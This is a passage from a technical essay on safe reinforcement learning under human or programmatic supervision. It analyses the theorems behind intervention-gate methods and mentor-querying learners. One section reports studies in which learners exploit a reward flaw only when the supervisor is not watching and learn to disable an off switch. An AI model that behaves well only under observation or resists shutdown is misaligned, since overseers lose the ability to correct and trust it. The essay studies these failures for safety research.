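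$$\bar V^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac1\eta+\frac{\gamma K'}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

where $K'$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the gate accepts in any state. For $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\eta=0.1$ and $K'=1$, the bound is $0.1\times(1+10+99)=11$, compared with 0.1 for the supervisor driving alone. As far as the theorem can tell, letting the learner take part could make the car 110 times as dangerous.

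Nine tenths of the 11 comes from the last term, which covers the risk that an accepted action leads to a state where the supervisor fails later. But the assumption already limits the supervisor's failures in every state, so bounding the risk of each step and adding up those bounds is enough.

Take a finite list of actions, and let $I(s,a)$ be the probability of failure in case the same action only sometimes fails. No single action can contribute more to the supervisor's risk than the total, so for any accepted action

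$$\pi_{\text{sup}}(a\mid s)\,I(s,a)\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(s,a)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\pi_{\text{sup}}(a\mid s)}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}$$

In the example, an accepted action fails at most 1% of the time and a correction at most 0.1% of the time. The discounted total is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(\eta(1-\gamma))=1$ instead of 11.

If each action either always fails or never fails, an action with a risk of at most 1% has zero risk. So whenever $\varepsilon<\eta$, no accepted action is unsafe, and only the supervisor's own actions during takeovers can cause failures. If the supervisor is in control for a fifth of the discounted time, these failures total at most 0.02, which is lower than the bound for the supervisor alone.

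Suppose the ditch beside the sloping road is unsafe, and the supervisor means to steer but coasts by accident 10% of the time. The supervisor's risk on the shoulder is then 0.1. With $\eta=0.1$, the gate accepts coasting on the shoulder, and the learner ends up in the ditch. With $\eta=0.2$, the gate rejects coasting, but the supervisor takes over and coasts into the ditch itself one time in ten. Restricting the supervisor to actions that pass its own gate would also prevent these failures.

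EGPO's gate tests whether an action is one the supervisor would usually take, which is only loosely related to whether it's dangerous. A supervisor who always steers would block coasting even in the centre, where the car can still recover. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, raising $\eta$ above 0.05 made the final policy worse, which they attributed to the learner having less freedom to explore.

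### A gap in the proof for continuous actions

Steering angles are continuous, so a policy gives each of them a *density* instead of a probability, and a density can exceed 1. Peng and colleagues show that the accepted unsafe actions have a volume of at most $\varepsilon/\eta$, and use this volume to bound the probability that the learner picks one of them. This step is valid only if the learner's density never exceeds 1, and they also use it to derive the term with $K'$.

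The gap matters when a learner concentrates on a small unsafe set. Suppose the steering angle is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the supervisor chooses uniformly, so that its density is 1 everywhere. Suppose also that a thousandth of the range is unsafe in every state and that the drive continues after a failure. Then $\varepsilon=0.001$, as before. With $\eta=0.1$ the gate accepts everything, so $K'=1$ and the theorem's bound is 11. But a learner that always steers within the unsafe thousandth has a density of 1,000 there. The gate never stops it, so it fails at all 100 steps.

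The theorem therefore needs another assumption. If the learner's density is at most $M$, an accepted action fails with probability at most $M\varepsilon/\eta$, and adding up the steps gives

$$\bar V^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac M\eta\Big)$$

For $M=1$ this is 1.1, and for $M=10$ it is 10.1. A learner's density usually rises as it settles on one action, so the guarantee tends to weaken during training. Any supervisor with a small unsafe region inside its usual range causes the same problem, even though a supervisor who chooses evenly from all angles is unrealistic. Entering that region may increase the learner's reward, for example if cutting a corner saves time.

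### Wrong corrections and missed interventions

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) replaces the program with a person. Its method, HACO, uses the person's judgement as the gate, because people can't give a probability for every possible steering angle. The learner learns from the takeovers without seeing the task reward.

The theorem has separate rates for two kinds of error. As before, $\varepsilon$ is the largest probability that a correction is unsafe. The second rate, $\kappa$, is for unsafe actions that the supervisor would let through. The published bound is

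$$\bar V^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\varepsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\Big]$$

When $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\kappa=0.01$, $K'=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, missed interventions contribute the most, at 1, compared with 0.1 from wrong corrections and about 0.01 from the last term.

The last line of the proof, however, changes $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon^2$ without justification. The preceding lines support only $\varepsilon$, which makes the last term 9.9 and the whole bound 11. The main danger would then appear to be how much freedom the supervisor allows, since $K'$ measures the size of the accepted set.

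The published theorem is still true if the learner's density is at most 1, because adding up the steps again gives something smaller:

$$\bar V^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon+\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound is 1.1 in the example, and missed interventions dominate it whenever $\kappa>\varepsilon$. Making the corrections ten times as safe would lower the bound only to 1.01, whereas halving the missed interventions would lower it to 0.6. Staying alert therefore matters more than driving better for a person who already drives well but gets bored watching.

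Li and colleagues describe $\kappa$ as a probability but define it as a volume of unsafe accepted actions, so their proof has the same gap as EGPO's. Defining $\kappa$ as the probability that the learner tries an unsafe action and the supervisor allows it would make the smaller bound valid for any density. But $\kappa$ would then depend on the learner as well as the supervisor. If the learner tries an unsafe action on 5% of steps and the supervisor misses a fifth of these, $\kappa$ is 0.01. If the learner tries unsafe actions twice as often and the supervisor still misses a fifth, $\kappa$ is 0.02.

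The bound doesn't depend on false alarms, so a supervisor who never lets the learner drive has $\kappa=0$ and the best possible guarantee. But under such a supervisor, the learner gets no experience of its own driving.

### Comparing the risk of two actions

Both theorems assume that the supervisor is safe in every state. This rules out states where a car is already sliding towards the ditch and nobody can stop it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) assumes only that the supervisor is safe from the start of the drive. In its setting, a failure ends the drive and no reward follows, so $\bar V$ is a discounted probability of failure and can't exceed 1.

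Their method, SAILR, uses an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the risk of failure if the learner takes action $a$ and the supervisor drives from then on. The gate fires when

$$\bar Q(s,a)>\bar Q(s,\pi_{\text{sup}})+\delta$$

that is, when the learner's action is riskier than the supervisor's by more than the tolerance $\delta$. With an always-steering supervisor on the sloping road and $\gamma=0.9$, coasting in the centre carries no risk, because the supervisor would steer back from the shoulder. Coasting on the shoulder has a risk of 0.9. Any tolerance below 0.9 therefore gives the gate that fires only on the shoulder, whereas EGPO's gate would block coasting in both places. In a state where the supervisor can't prevent a failure either, no action is riskier than the supervisor's own, so the gate stays silent and the learner is free to try something else.

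If the estimate is exact and $\delta=0$, every executed action is on average no riskier than the supervisor's. By the performance difference lemma, the executed policy is then at least as safe as the supervisor over the whole drive. For an inexact estimate, Wagener and colleagues require

$$\bar Q(s,a)+\sigma\ \ge\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\bar Q(s',\pi_{\text{sup}})\big]$$

in every safe state, with the risk equal to 1 on entering an unsafe state. This means that the estimated risk may turn out one step later to have been too low by at most $\sigma$. Overestimating the risk is allowed. Let $p_0$ be the estimated risk of the supervisor driving from the start. Then for any learner, however bad,

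$$\bar V^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}\ \le\ p_0+\frac{\min\{\sigma+\delta,\,2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $p_0=0.01$, $\sigma=0$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the bound is 0.02. With $\delta=0.01$ it is 1.01, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1, though an intermediate step of the proof still gives about 0.5. Errors in the estimate matter just as much. An estimate within 0.0001 of an exact one can have a $\sigma$ of about 0.0002, which adds another 0.02 to the bound. Planning a few steps ahead does little to correct a poor estimate, because $k$ steps only multiply $\sigma$ by $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma=0.99$, ten steps reduce it by about 10%.

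A weak supervisor also makes the gate overcautious. Suppose the learner could cross a patch of ice safely, but the supervisor would skid on it. $\bar Q$ estimates the risk of an action if the supervisor drives from the next step on, so driving onto the ice gets a high estimate and the gate blocks it. Wagener and colleagues prove that among the safest gates of this kind with $\delta=0$, the one based on the safest possible policy leaves the learner the most room to explore. They suggest using the lowest risk estimate for each action when there are several supervisors.

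Xue and colleagues later proved a bound on training cost for a gate based on the value of actions, when the learner may eventually surpass the supervisor.

### How a learner comes to rely on the guard

The bounds so far apply only while the supervisor is guarding the car, and a learner trained this way may be unable to drive alone. Under EGPO's gate, if the learner proposes a crash-causing action at every step, the supervisor takes over every time, and the car earns the full reward the supervisor would earn by driving. Unless training penalizes takeovers, it gives the learner no incentive to drive well.

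This happened in both driving methods. When Peng and colleagues removed the limit on interventions, the supervisor was in control most of the time. When tested alone, the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road and completed none of its test drives, compared with 85% for the full method. Li and colleagues found the same behavior when they removed HACO's penalty for takeovers, and the success rate fell from 83% to zero.

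The way the training data record a takeover affects how this happens. Suppose the learner proposes to coast on the shoulder of the sloping road and the supervisor steers instead. As before, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a car that always steers in the centre, steering on the shoulder is worth 9 and coasting there is worth 0.

| What the data record for this step | What coasting on the shoulder seems to be worth |
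|---|---|
| Coasting, followed by what the supervisor achieved | 9 |
| Steering, followed by what the supervisor achieved | unknown, since the data never show it |
| Coasting, followed by a penalty of 1 and the end of the drive | $-1$ |

Recording the proposed action with the real outcome wrongly attributes the effect of the supervisor's steering to coasting. Recording the executed action avoids this error, but the learner then gets no data on what coasting would have done.

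Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse what different algorithms learn when something keeps overriding their actions and the data record the executed actions. They prove that Q-learning, which estimates each action's value assuming that the best action follows, converges to the best policy for a world without overrides. So does a version of Sarsa, another standard algorithm, that updates its estimates with the next action the learner *would* have taken. If Sarsa instead uses the next action actually executed, it accounts for future overrides but ignores any override of its current action. Algorithms that search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt fully to overrides.

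They tested this in a small decision problem. The learner chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and a random switch reverses its choice 10% of the time. Both versions have a flaw in the reward that the learner can exploit for an extra point. Before the real task, the supervisor runs the policy in simulation and aborts the real task if it sees the policy exploit the flaw. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs.

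| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Sarsa with intended actions | real task | exploits | tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | $-2.6$ |
| Sarsa with executed actions | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | real task | behaves | exploits | 2.7 |

The evolution strategy received the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the algorithms with the lowest reward may be preferable because the supervisor can see their attempts to exploit the flaw. In another test, the evolution strategy and Sarsa with executed actions learned to disable an off switch, but Q-learning did not.

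Q-learning can still leave the learner reliant on the guard, even though it learns as if there were no guard. The proof requires the car to execute every action in every state again and again, and a guard prevents some of these actions. Under a perfect guard, the car never coasts on the shoulder, so Q-learning's estimate for coasting there stays at its initial value. If that value is above 9, the learner coasts into the ditch once the guard is gone.

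This may also explain part of the failure in HACO. Its value update uses the executed action and then the action the learner would take next, which is the form of Sarsa that should ignore overrides. The learner still drove off the road when takeovers carried no penalty. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to abuse the human's help, but it may have lacked data on what happens when nobody steps in, because the human always intervened.

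In either case, the remedy is to make takeovers costly. EGPO limits the discounted number $N_\pi$ of steps under supervisor control by maximising

$$V^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}-\lambda\,(N_\pi-C)$$

where $C$ is the limit, set to 20 steps per drive. The program raises the price $\lambda$ when takeovers exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. A simple version of this adjustment was unstable and cut the success rate to 67%, so Peng and colleagues use a controller that also responds to how large the excess has been over time and how fast it is changing. HACO charges for the first step of each takeover, and charges more if the learner's action was very different from the human's, which also softens the effect of late reactions.

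These penalties worked well in the experiments, but neither comes with a bound for the learner acting without the supervisor. A limit of 20 steps per drive still allows 20 moments when the car would have crashed without help.

### A guarantee for driving alone

SAILR does give such a bound. It trains the learner on a *surrogate problem*, in which an action that triggers the gate incurs a penalty of 1 and ends the drive, as in the last row of the table on recording a takeover. In the real car, the supervisor then drives to safety, but the learner gets no credit for that part. Ending episodes this way did harm in the lander experiments, but SAILR's learner also receives the task reward, so it has an incentive to do the task as well as avoid the penalty.

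Suppose that training finds a policy $\hat\pi$ within $\alpha$ of the best possible value in the surrogate problem. For any comparison policy $\pi_c$, let $P(\pi_c)$ be the discounted probability that it would ever trigger the gate. Wagener and colleagues prove that without the guard,

$$V^{\pi_c}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}P(\pi_c)+\alpha$$

$$\bar V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ p_0+\frac{\min\{\sigma+\delta,\,2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

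The safety bound is the training bound plus $\alpha$. A drive with the guard and a drive without it are identical until the gate first fires, so the learner alone can exceed the guarded car's risk by at most the probability of triggering the gate. Each time the learner triggers the gate, the learner loses at least 1 compared with a policy that takes an accepted action instead. A policy within $\alpha$ of the best can lose at most $\alpha$ in this way, so it triggers the gate with discounted probability at most $\alpha$.

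The reward bound limits how much reward the learner can lose because of the guard. If the best policy never triggers the gate, the learner's reward comes within $\alpha$ of that policy's, even if the supervisor earns very little, as in one experiment where it could only brake. If the best policy has a 5% chance of triggering the gate, the learner may lose 10 out of a possible 100 in reward at $\gamma=0.99$, and at 50% the bound gives no guarantee.

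The safety bound requires very accurate training. Reward is measured on a scale of 100, so a policy with $\alpha=0.05$ falls short of the optimum by at most 0.05% of the scale, yet this still adds 0.05 to the risk. A larger penalty makes the requirement much easier to meet. Wagener and colleagues also prove a version for a penalty of any size $R$, in which the extra risk is $\alpha/R$ and the factor in front of $P(\pi_c)$ is $R+1/(1-\gamma)$. With $R=20$, a policy within 1 of the optimum adds only 0.05 to the risk, while the factor rises from 101 to 120. The larger penalty is worthwhile if the learner can still get equally close to the optimum.

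The argument also depends on the gate leaving at least one acceptable action in every state. Suppose a fast road earns 1 per step for twenty steps and ends at a wall, where the gate rejects everything the learner could do. A slow road earns 0.1 per step forever, for a value of 10. The fast road earns about 18.2 before the wall, and the discounted penalty there is only 0.8, so the learner drives at the wall. The guard always prevents the crash, but the learner crashes every time without it. A larger penalty would help on this road, but for any fixed penalty, a long enough fast road would still have a higher value than the slow one.

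SAILR's gate meets the condition if the learner can take the same actions as the supervisor, because the action with the lowest estimated risk always passes the gate. A stop button may not meet it, because stopping may not be one of the learner's actions.

Wagener and colleagues tested gates on a simulated running robot that had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. One gate used a simple prediction of the height after the next action. It prevented every violation during training, but the learner was consistently unsafe once it ran alone. They think the gate probably left no acceptable action in some states. A gate that planned several steps ahead produced learners that stayed safe after it was removed. A lack of violations during training is therefore poor evidence that a learner will be safe without the gate.

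### Collisions during training

The measured results come from simulators and date from 2021 and 2022. Peng and colleagues ran a small test of EGPO with a human supervisor on one map, and Li and colleagues ran HACO on 50 training maps. Both groups compared their method with SAC-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that learns without a guard and adjusts its own penalty for collisions.

| Method | Training steps | Total violations | Violations per 1,000 steps | Test success |
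|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO with a human | 15,000 | 6 | 0.4 | 90% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, same map | 185,000 | 453 | 2.4 | 94% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, same 50 maps | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% |

HACO had about one-sixtieth as many violations in total as SAC-Lagrangian, mostly because it trained for only a thirty-third as long. Per step, it had a little over half as many. The per-step comparison somewhat understates the guard's benefit, because SAC-Lagrangian's average includes a long period in which the learner had already improved. Still, much of the benefit of human supervision in these tests came from faster learning, which the bounds on unsafe actions don't cover.

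Other methods with a human guard also had few violations. HG-DAgger had 38 and a related method had 77, each in a single run of about 20,000 steps after training on recordings. HG-DAgger's learner completed only 4% of its test drives, so a guard can keep training fairly safe even if the learner learns almost nothing from it.

As the theory predicts, violations during training went up when Peng and colleagues replaced EGPO's usual supervisor with programs that completed only 60% or 30% of their own drives. Nobody measured $\varepsilon$ or $\kappa$ in these experiments, so they don't show how tight the bounds are. HACO's rate of one violation per 1,000 steps corresponds to a $\bar V$ of about 0.1 at $\gamma=0.99$, if the rate stays constant over time.

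HACO's 30 violations happened within about 50 minutes of training. A simulator can reset the car after each one. But where an accident can't be undone, a low average rate of violations isn't enough, and the learner may have to ask for help before it acts.

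## Learners that ask for help when mistakes cannot be undone

A driver who doesn't know whether the ice on a lake will hold a car can ask a local instead of driving onto it. Similarly, a learner can act alone in familiar situations and hand control to a supervisor in unfamiliar ones, before anything goes wrong. Papers on this approach call the supervisor a *mentor*. The mentor doesn't have to watch for mistakes, and the learner finds out what is safe without trying dangerous actions.

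### Why ordinary regret bounds fail

A typical regret bound only requires the average shortfall per step to go to zero. If the number of mistakes grows as $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, a learner makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and the average is negligible. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of permanently wrecking the car, the car has only about a 0.004% chance of surviving. Such a bound is useful if the car is reset after each crash, as it was in the simulators, or can always recover.

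Without such an assumption, trial and error alone can't guarantee anything. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show this with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. A learner that picks at random ends up in Hell half the time, where nothing it learns later can raise its reward.

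Some analyses avoid the problem by comparing the learner with the best policy starting from the learner's current state. By that standard, the coasting car on the sloping road counts as optimal once it is in the ditch, because no policy would earn any reward there.

### Putting catastrophe into the objective

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set the task of surviving almost as often as the mentor would. At each step the learner sees a state $s_t$, which is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and either acts or asks. If it asks, it executes the mentor's action. Let $p_t(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving all $T$ steps, and the regret is

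$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^T p_t\big(s_t,\pi_{\text{sup}}(s_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^T p_t(s_t,a_t)$$

The learner never observes $p_t$, because people can see whether a car crashed but not how likely the crash was. Its only feedback is the mentor's answers.

The aim is for both the expected total regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to go to zero as the run length $T$ grows. Total regret can shrink because the learner knows $T$ in advance and is more cautious from the start when the run is longer.

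To learn anything about states it hasn't asked about, the learner needs some link between states. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*:

$$\big|p_t(s,\pi_{\text{sup}}(s))-p_t(s,\pi_{\text{sup}}(s'))\big|\ \le\ L\,\|s-s'\|$$

If $s'$ is close to $s$, doing in $s$ what the mentor would do in $s'$ is about as safe as doing what the mentor would do in $s$.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

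Local generalisation alone does not make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1, which means the learner is almost certain not to survive although the mentor certainly would. This holds even if the states are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows them all in advance.

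The proof divides the interval into $f$ equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action carries no risk at the edges of a section and a risk of $L/(2f)$ in the middle, the most that local generalisation permits. An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so the learner chooses the wrong action half the time on average in sections where it has never asked for help.

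The number of sections has to be much larger than the number of questions, so that most sections stay unexplored, but much smaller than $T$. With $T$ sections, each mistake would reduce the learner's chance of survival so little that it would survive with a probability of at least $e^{-L/2}$, or 61% for $L=1$. The proof therefore uses the geometric mean of the number of questions and $T$. If the learner asks 10,000 times in a million steps, there are 100,000 sections and it survives about 32% of the time. With a million questions in a billion steps, it survives about 2% of the time.

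### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar states

What makes this example so hard is that the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result assumes that the policy belongs to a known class $\Pi$ that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. For two actions, either of the following is enough:

- $\Pi$ has a finite *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of states on which its policies can produce every possible combination of actions. The states must also be *$\sigma$-smooth*, which means that no set of states is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform draw.
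- $\Pi$ has a finite *Littlestone dimension* $d$, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner by choosing each state in light of what came before. The states can then be anything.

The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard method for online learning, with a check on distance. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It draws a policy at random from a finite set that approximates $\Pi$, in proportion to the policies' current weights, and takes that policy's action as its proposal.
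2. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. If the mentor has no recorded answer with the same action within a distance $\tau$, the learner asks, follows the mentor and records the answer.
4. Otherwise it carries out the proposal.

Suppose the state is a car's position across the road, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The mentor coasts at positions up to 0.6 and steers left beyond that. The wrong action is fatal with a probability equal to the car's distance from 0.6, which satisfies local generalisation with $L=1$. Each candidate policy follows the same rule but has its turning point at one of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The example uses $\tau=0.1$ and omits the random questions in step 2.

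| Position | Proposal | Nearest record of that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | coast | none | asks, mentor coasts |
| 0.37 | coast | 0.30 | coasts alone, correctly |
| 0.85 | coast | 0.30 | asks, mentor steers |
| 0.66 | steer | 0.85 | asks, mentor steers |
| 0.58 | steer | 0.66 | steers alone, wrongly |

Coasting at 0.85 would have been fatal a quarter of the time, but the learner didn't try it because the nearest record of coasting was too far away. Steering at 0.58 was also a mistake, but its risk was only 2%.

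The distance check lets the learner act alone only within $\tau$ of a state where the mentor took the same action. By local generalisation, each unassisted mistake then adds a risk of at most $L\tau$. The difference between two products of probabilities is at most the sum of the differences between their factors, so $M$ unassisted mistakes give a regret of at most $ML\tau$. Hedge keeps $M$ small, using the random questions in step 2 as a fair sample of how often each policy is wrong.

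A smaller $\tau$ makes mistakes cheaper but leads to more questions, since covering an $n$-dimensional space takes on the order of $1/\tau^n$ answers. Plaut and colleagues balance the two with $\tau=T^{-2/(2n+1)}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]=O\Big(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{questions}]=O\Big(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac d\sigma\log T+W^n\Big)\Big)$$

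where $W$ is the largest distance between any two states the learner meets, and $\sigma$ drops out in the Littlestone case. For a million steps in one dimension, without constants and logarithms, the regret is about 0.01 and the learner asks on 10% of steps. In ten dimensions, the corresponding figures are 0.52 and 72%, and it would take $10^{21}$ steps to reduce the regret to 0.1. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, so the result is mainly a proof that the problem is solvable.

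The assumption of local generalisation is also hard to drop. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and smooth states.

### From survival to reward

A learner can survive without doing its task, like a car parked forever at the side of the road. A subtler limitation of the 2024 result is that it compares the learner with the mentor in the states the learner reaches. If the learner has driven into a dead end, the mentor may do no better there.

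The 2025 extension compares a run by the mentor with a run by the learner from the same starting state, each with a reward between 0 and 1 per step. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is now $T-1$. The extension applies local generalisation to the transitions, requiring that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state lead to nearly the same distribution over next states.

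The proof has three parts. First, a learner that gets feedback on every step can instead ask $k$ random questions, which multiplies its regret bound by $T/k$. Second, adding the distance check makes this learner avoid catastrophe. Third, Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, with no changes to the algorithm.

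This last part follows because the learner never sees $p_t$. Take the additive version of the earlier guarantee, in which the summed difference between the mentor's and the learner's $p_t$ is at most some small $\xi$. The bound holds for every $p_t$ that satisfies local generalisation, so we can choose one. Let $p_t(s,a)$ be the probability of being in some set of states at a given later time if the learner takes $a$ now and the mentor chooses every later action. The differences then telescope, as in the performance difference lemma, to the difference between the mentor's and the learner's chances of being in that set.

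At any given time, then, the mentor's probability of being in any given set of states exceeds the learner's by at most $\xi$. The learner therefore loses at most $\xi$ in reward per step from being in worse states, or $T\xi$ in total. If the reward also satisfies local generalisation, setting $p_t$ to the reward itself bounds the total loss from worse actions by another $\xi$. The total regret is then at most $(T+1)\xi$. Plaut and colleagues also prove a version without the condition on the reward.

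With the settings Plaut and colleagues choose, both regret and the number of questions grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic and constant factors. Ignoring those factors, over a million steps in one dimension, the average regret is about 3% per step and the learner asks questions on about 3% of steps. In ten dimensions, both figures are about 53%. They note that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained the same exponent for regret in problems where every mistake is recoverable. Irreversible mistakes therefore don't worsen the known rate when a mentor is available, though the two results depend on different assumptions.

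The algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It must compute distances between states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector is a major open problem. They also assume that the learner sees the full state and knows the policy class. Starting from recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably, because the learner would not have to cover the whole space by asking.

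### Assuming the worst about the unknown

Another approach uses beliefs about how the world works instead of distances. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the learner sees the reward and assigns a probability to each of a countable set of world-models. It takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them.

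Suppose a learner can take a shortcut across a frozen lake or stay on the road. It gives 98% probability to a model in which the shortcut has a value of 1, and 2% to a model in which the shortcut ends all reward and has a value of 0. The road has a value of 0.6 in both. With $\beta=0.95$, the learner considers only the first model and takes the shortcut. With $\beta=0.99$, it considers both, so the shortcut's worst case is 0 and the learner takes the road.

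A learner this pessimistic would never find out on its own whether the ice is safe, so it has a mentor. At each step, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor's policy from its beliefs and computes what the mentor would earn under them. It asks for help when this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its own worst-case value is zero. If the mentor crosses safe ice in the sampled models, the difference is 0.4, so with a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the learner asks one time in five. Once it has seen the mentor cross safely, it can rule out the second model and take the shortcut itself.

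Cohen and Hutter assume that the learner's models include the true world and the mentor's policy, and that true rewards stay above some positive minimum. They prove that the learner's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero, but they give no rate for either result. The value comparison starts from the learner's current situation, so this guarantee could still hold after an irreversible mistake, such as driving a car into a ditch.

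Safety comes from a separate theorem about events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, and let $w_E$ be the prior probability of a model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. The probability that the learner itself ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

Until $E$ happens, this model predicts the same observations as the true one, so no data from before $E$ can distinguish the two. While the learner still considers this model, any plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner chooses another plan or asks for help. The designers don't need to know what $E$ is, as long as the class of world-models includes one that detects it.

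If $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping the probability below 1% requires $\beta$ to be at least $1-10^{-8}$. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only when the model class is very simple.

### Imitating a mentor without restarts

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same caution to imitation. The learner receives no reward and tracks only how probable it is that the mentor is following each candidate policy. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its most probable candidates assigns to that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the mentor for help with the remaining probability.

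Suppose two candidate policies remain for a car on the shoulder. One steers 90% of the time and coasts 10%, while the other steers 70% and coasts 30%. The learner takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it steers with probability 0.7 and coasts with probability 0.1. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2, which shrinks as the two policies' probabilities get closer.

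Let $w$ be the prior probability of the mentor's true policy and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. A candidate counts as leading if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of all candidates at least as likely, itself included. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ B,\qquad B=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

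By Hölder's inequality, the expected number of questions in $T$ steps is at most $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. This rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the state space. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true policy stays among the leading candidates throughout.

However, the constant $B$ is enormous. In a simulated example, the mentor chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, and the learner has 531,441 candidate policies. For $\alpha=10^{-14}$ and equal prior probabilities, $B$ is about $2\times10^{50}$. Yet in 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation. None of the clients quit, although they would have left if their recommendations had clearly stopped matching their tastes.

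Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of bad events, assuming that an action has the same effects whoever takes it. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the mentor in control throughout, it is also unlikely with the learner. But the bound shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the mentor. With two actions, $\alpha=0.01$, $w=0.1$ and 1,000 steps, the bound is uninformative unless that probability is below about $10^{-34{,}500}$.

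A cruder argument gives a tighter bound over short runs. While the true policy is among the leading candidates, the learner acting alone is never more likely to take an action than the mentor would be. Including the times the learner asks for help, the action's total probability is at most twice the mentor's. Over $t$ steps, an event is therefore at most $2^t$ times as likely as it would be under the mentor. For 1,000 steps, this bound is below 1 only if the mentor's probability is below about $10^{-301}$. Even so, the published bound in this example is better only for runs of more than about 1.5 billion steps. Both arguments imply that the learner never does anything the mentor would never do, as long as the true policy stays among the leading candidates.

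### When the mentor makes a mistake

In all of these models, the learner executes the mentor's answer, so a single mistake by the mentor can be fatal however cautious the learner is. The safety guarantees are all relative to what the mentor does. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error at each step, it has only a 37% chance of surviving a million steps, and a learner with a regret of 0.01 may survive 36% of the time. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

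A mentor's mistake that does no immediate harm can still affect what the learner does later. Suppose the mentor in the road example once coasts at 0.85 by accident and, by luck, no harm results. The algorithm never deletes a record, so from then on the learner may coast anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95 if the policy drawn by Hedge proposes it.

The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the local generalisation assumption restricts the mentor as well as the world. Even a mentor who always starts steering at 0.7 instead of 0.6 violates it. Just above 0.7, coasting carries a 10% risk and steering carries none, yet the mentor coasts just below 0.7, so no finite $L$ is large enough. A mentor who always coasts satisfies the assumption, but the learner is then only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as that mentor. Plaut and colleagues allow for a suboptimal mentor, but wherever that mentor switches actions,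 the two actions must be about equally safe.

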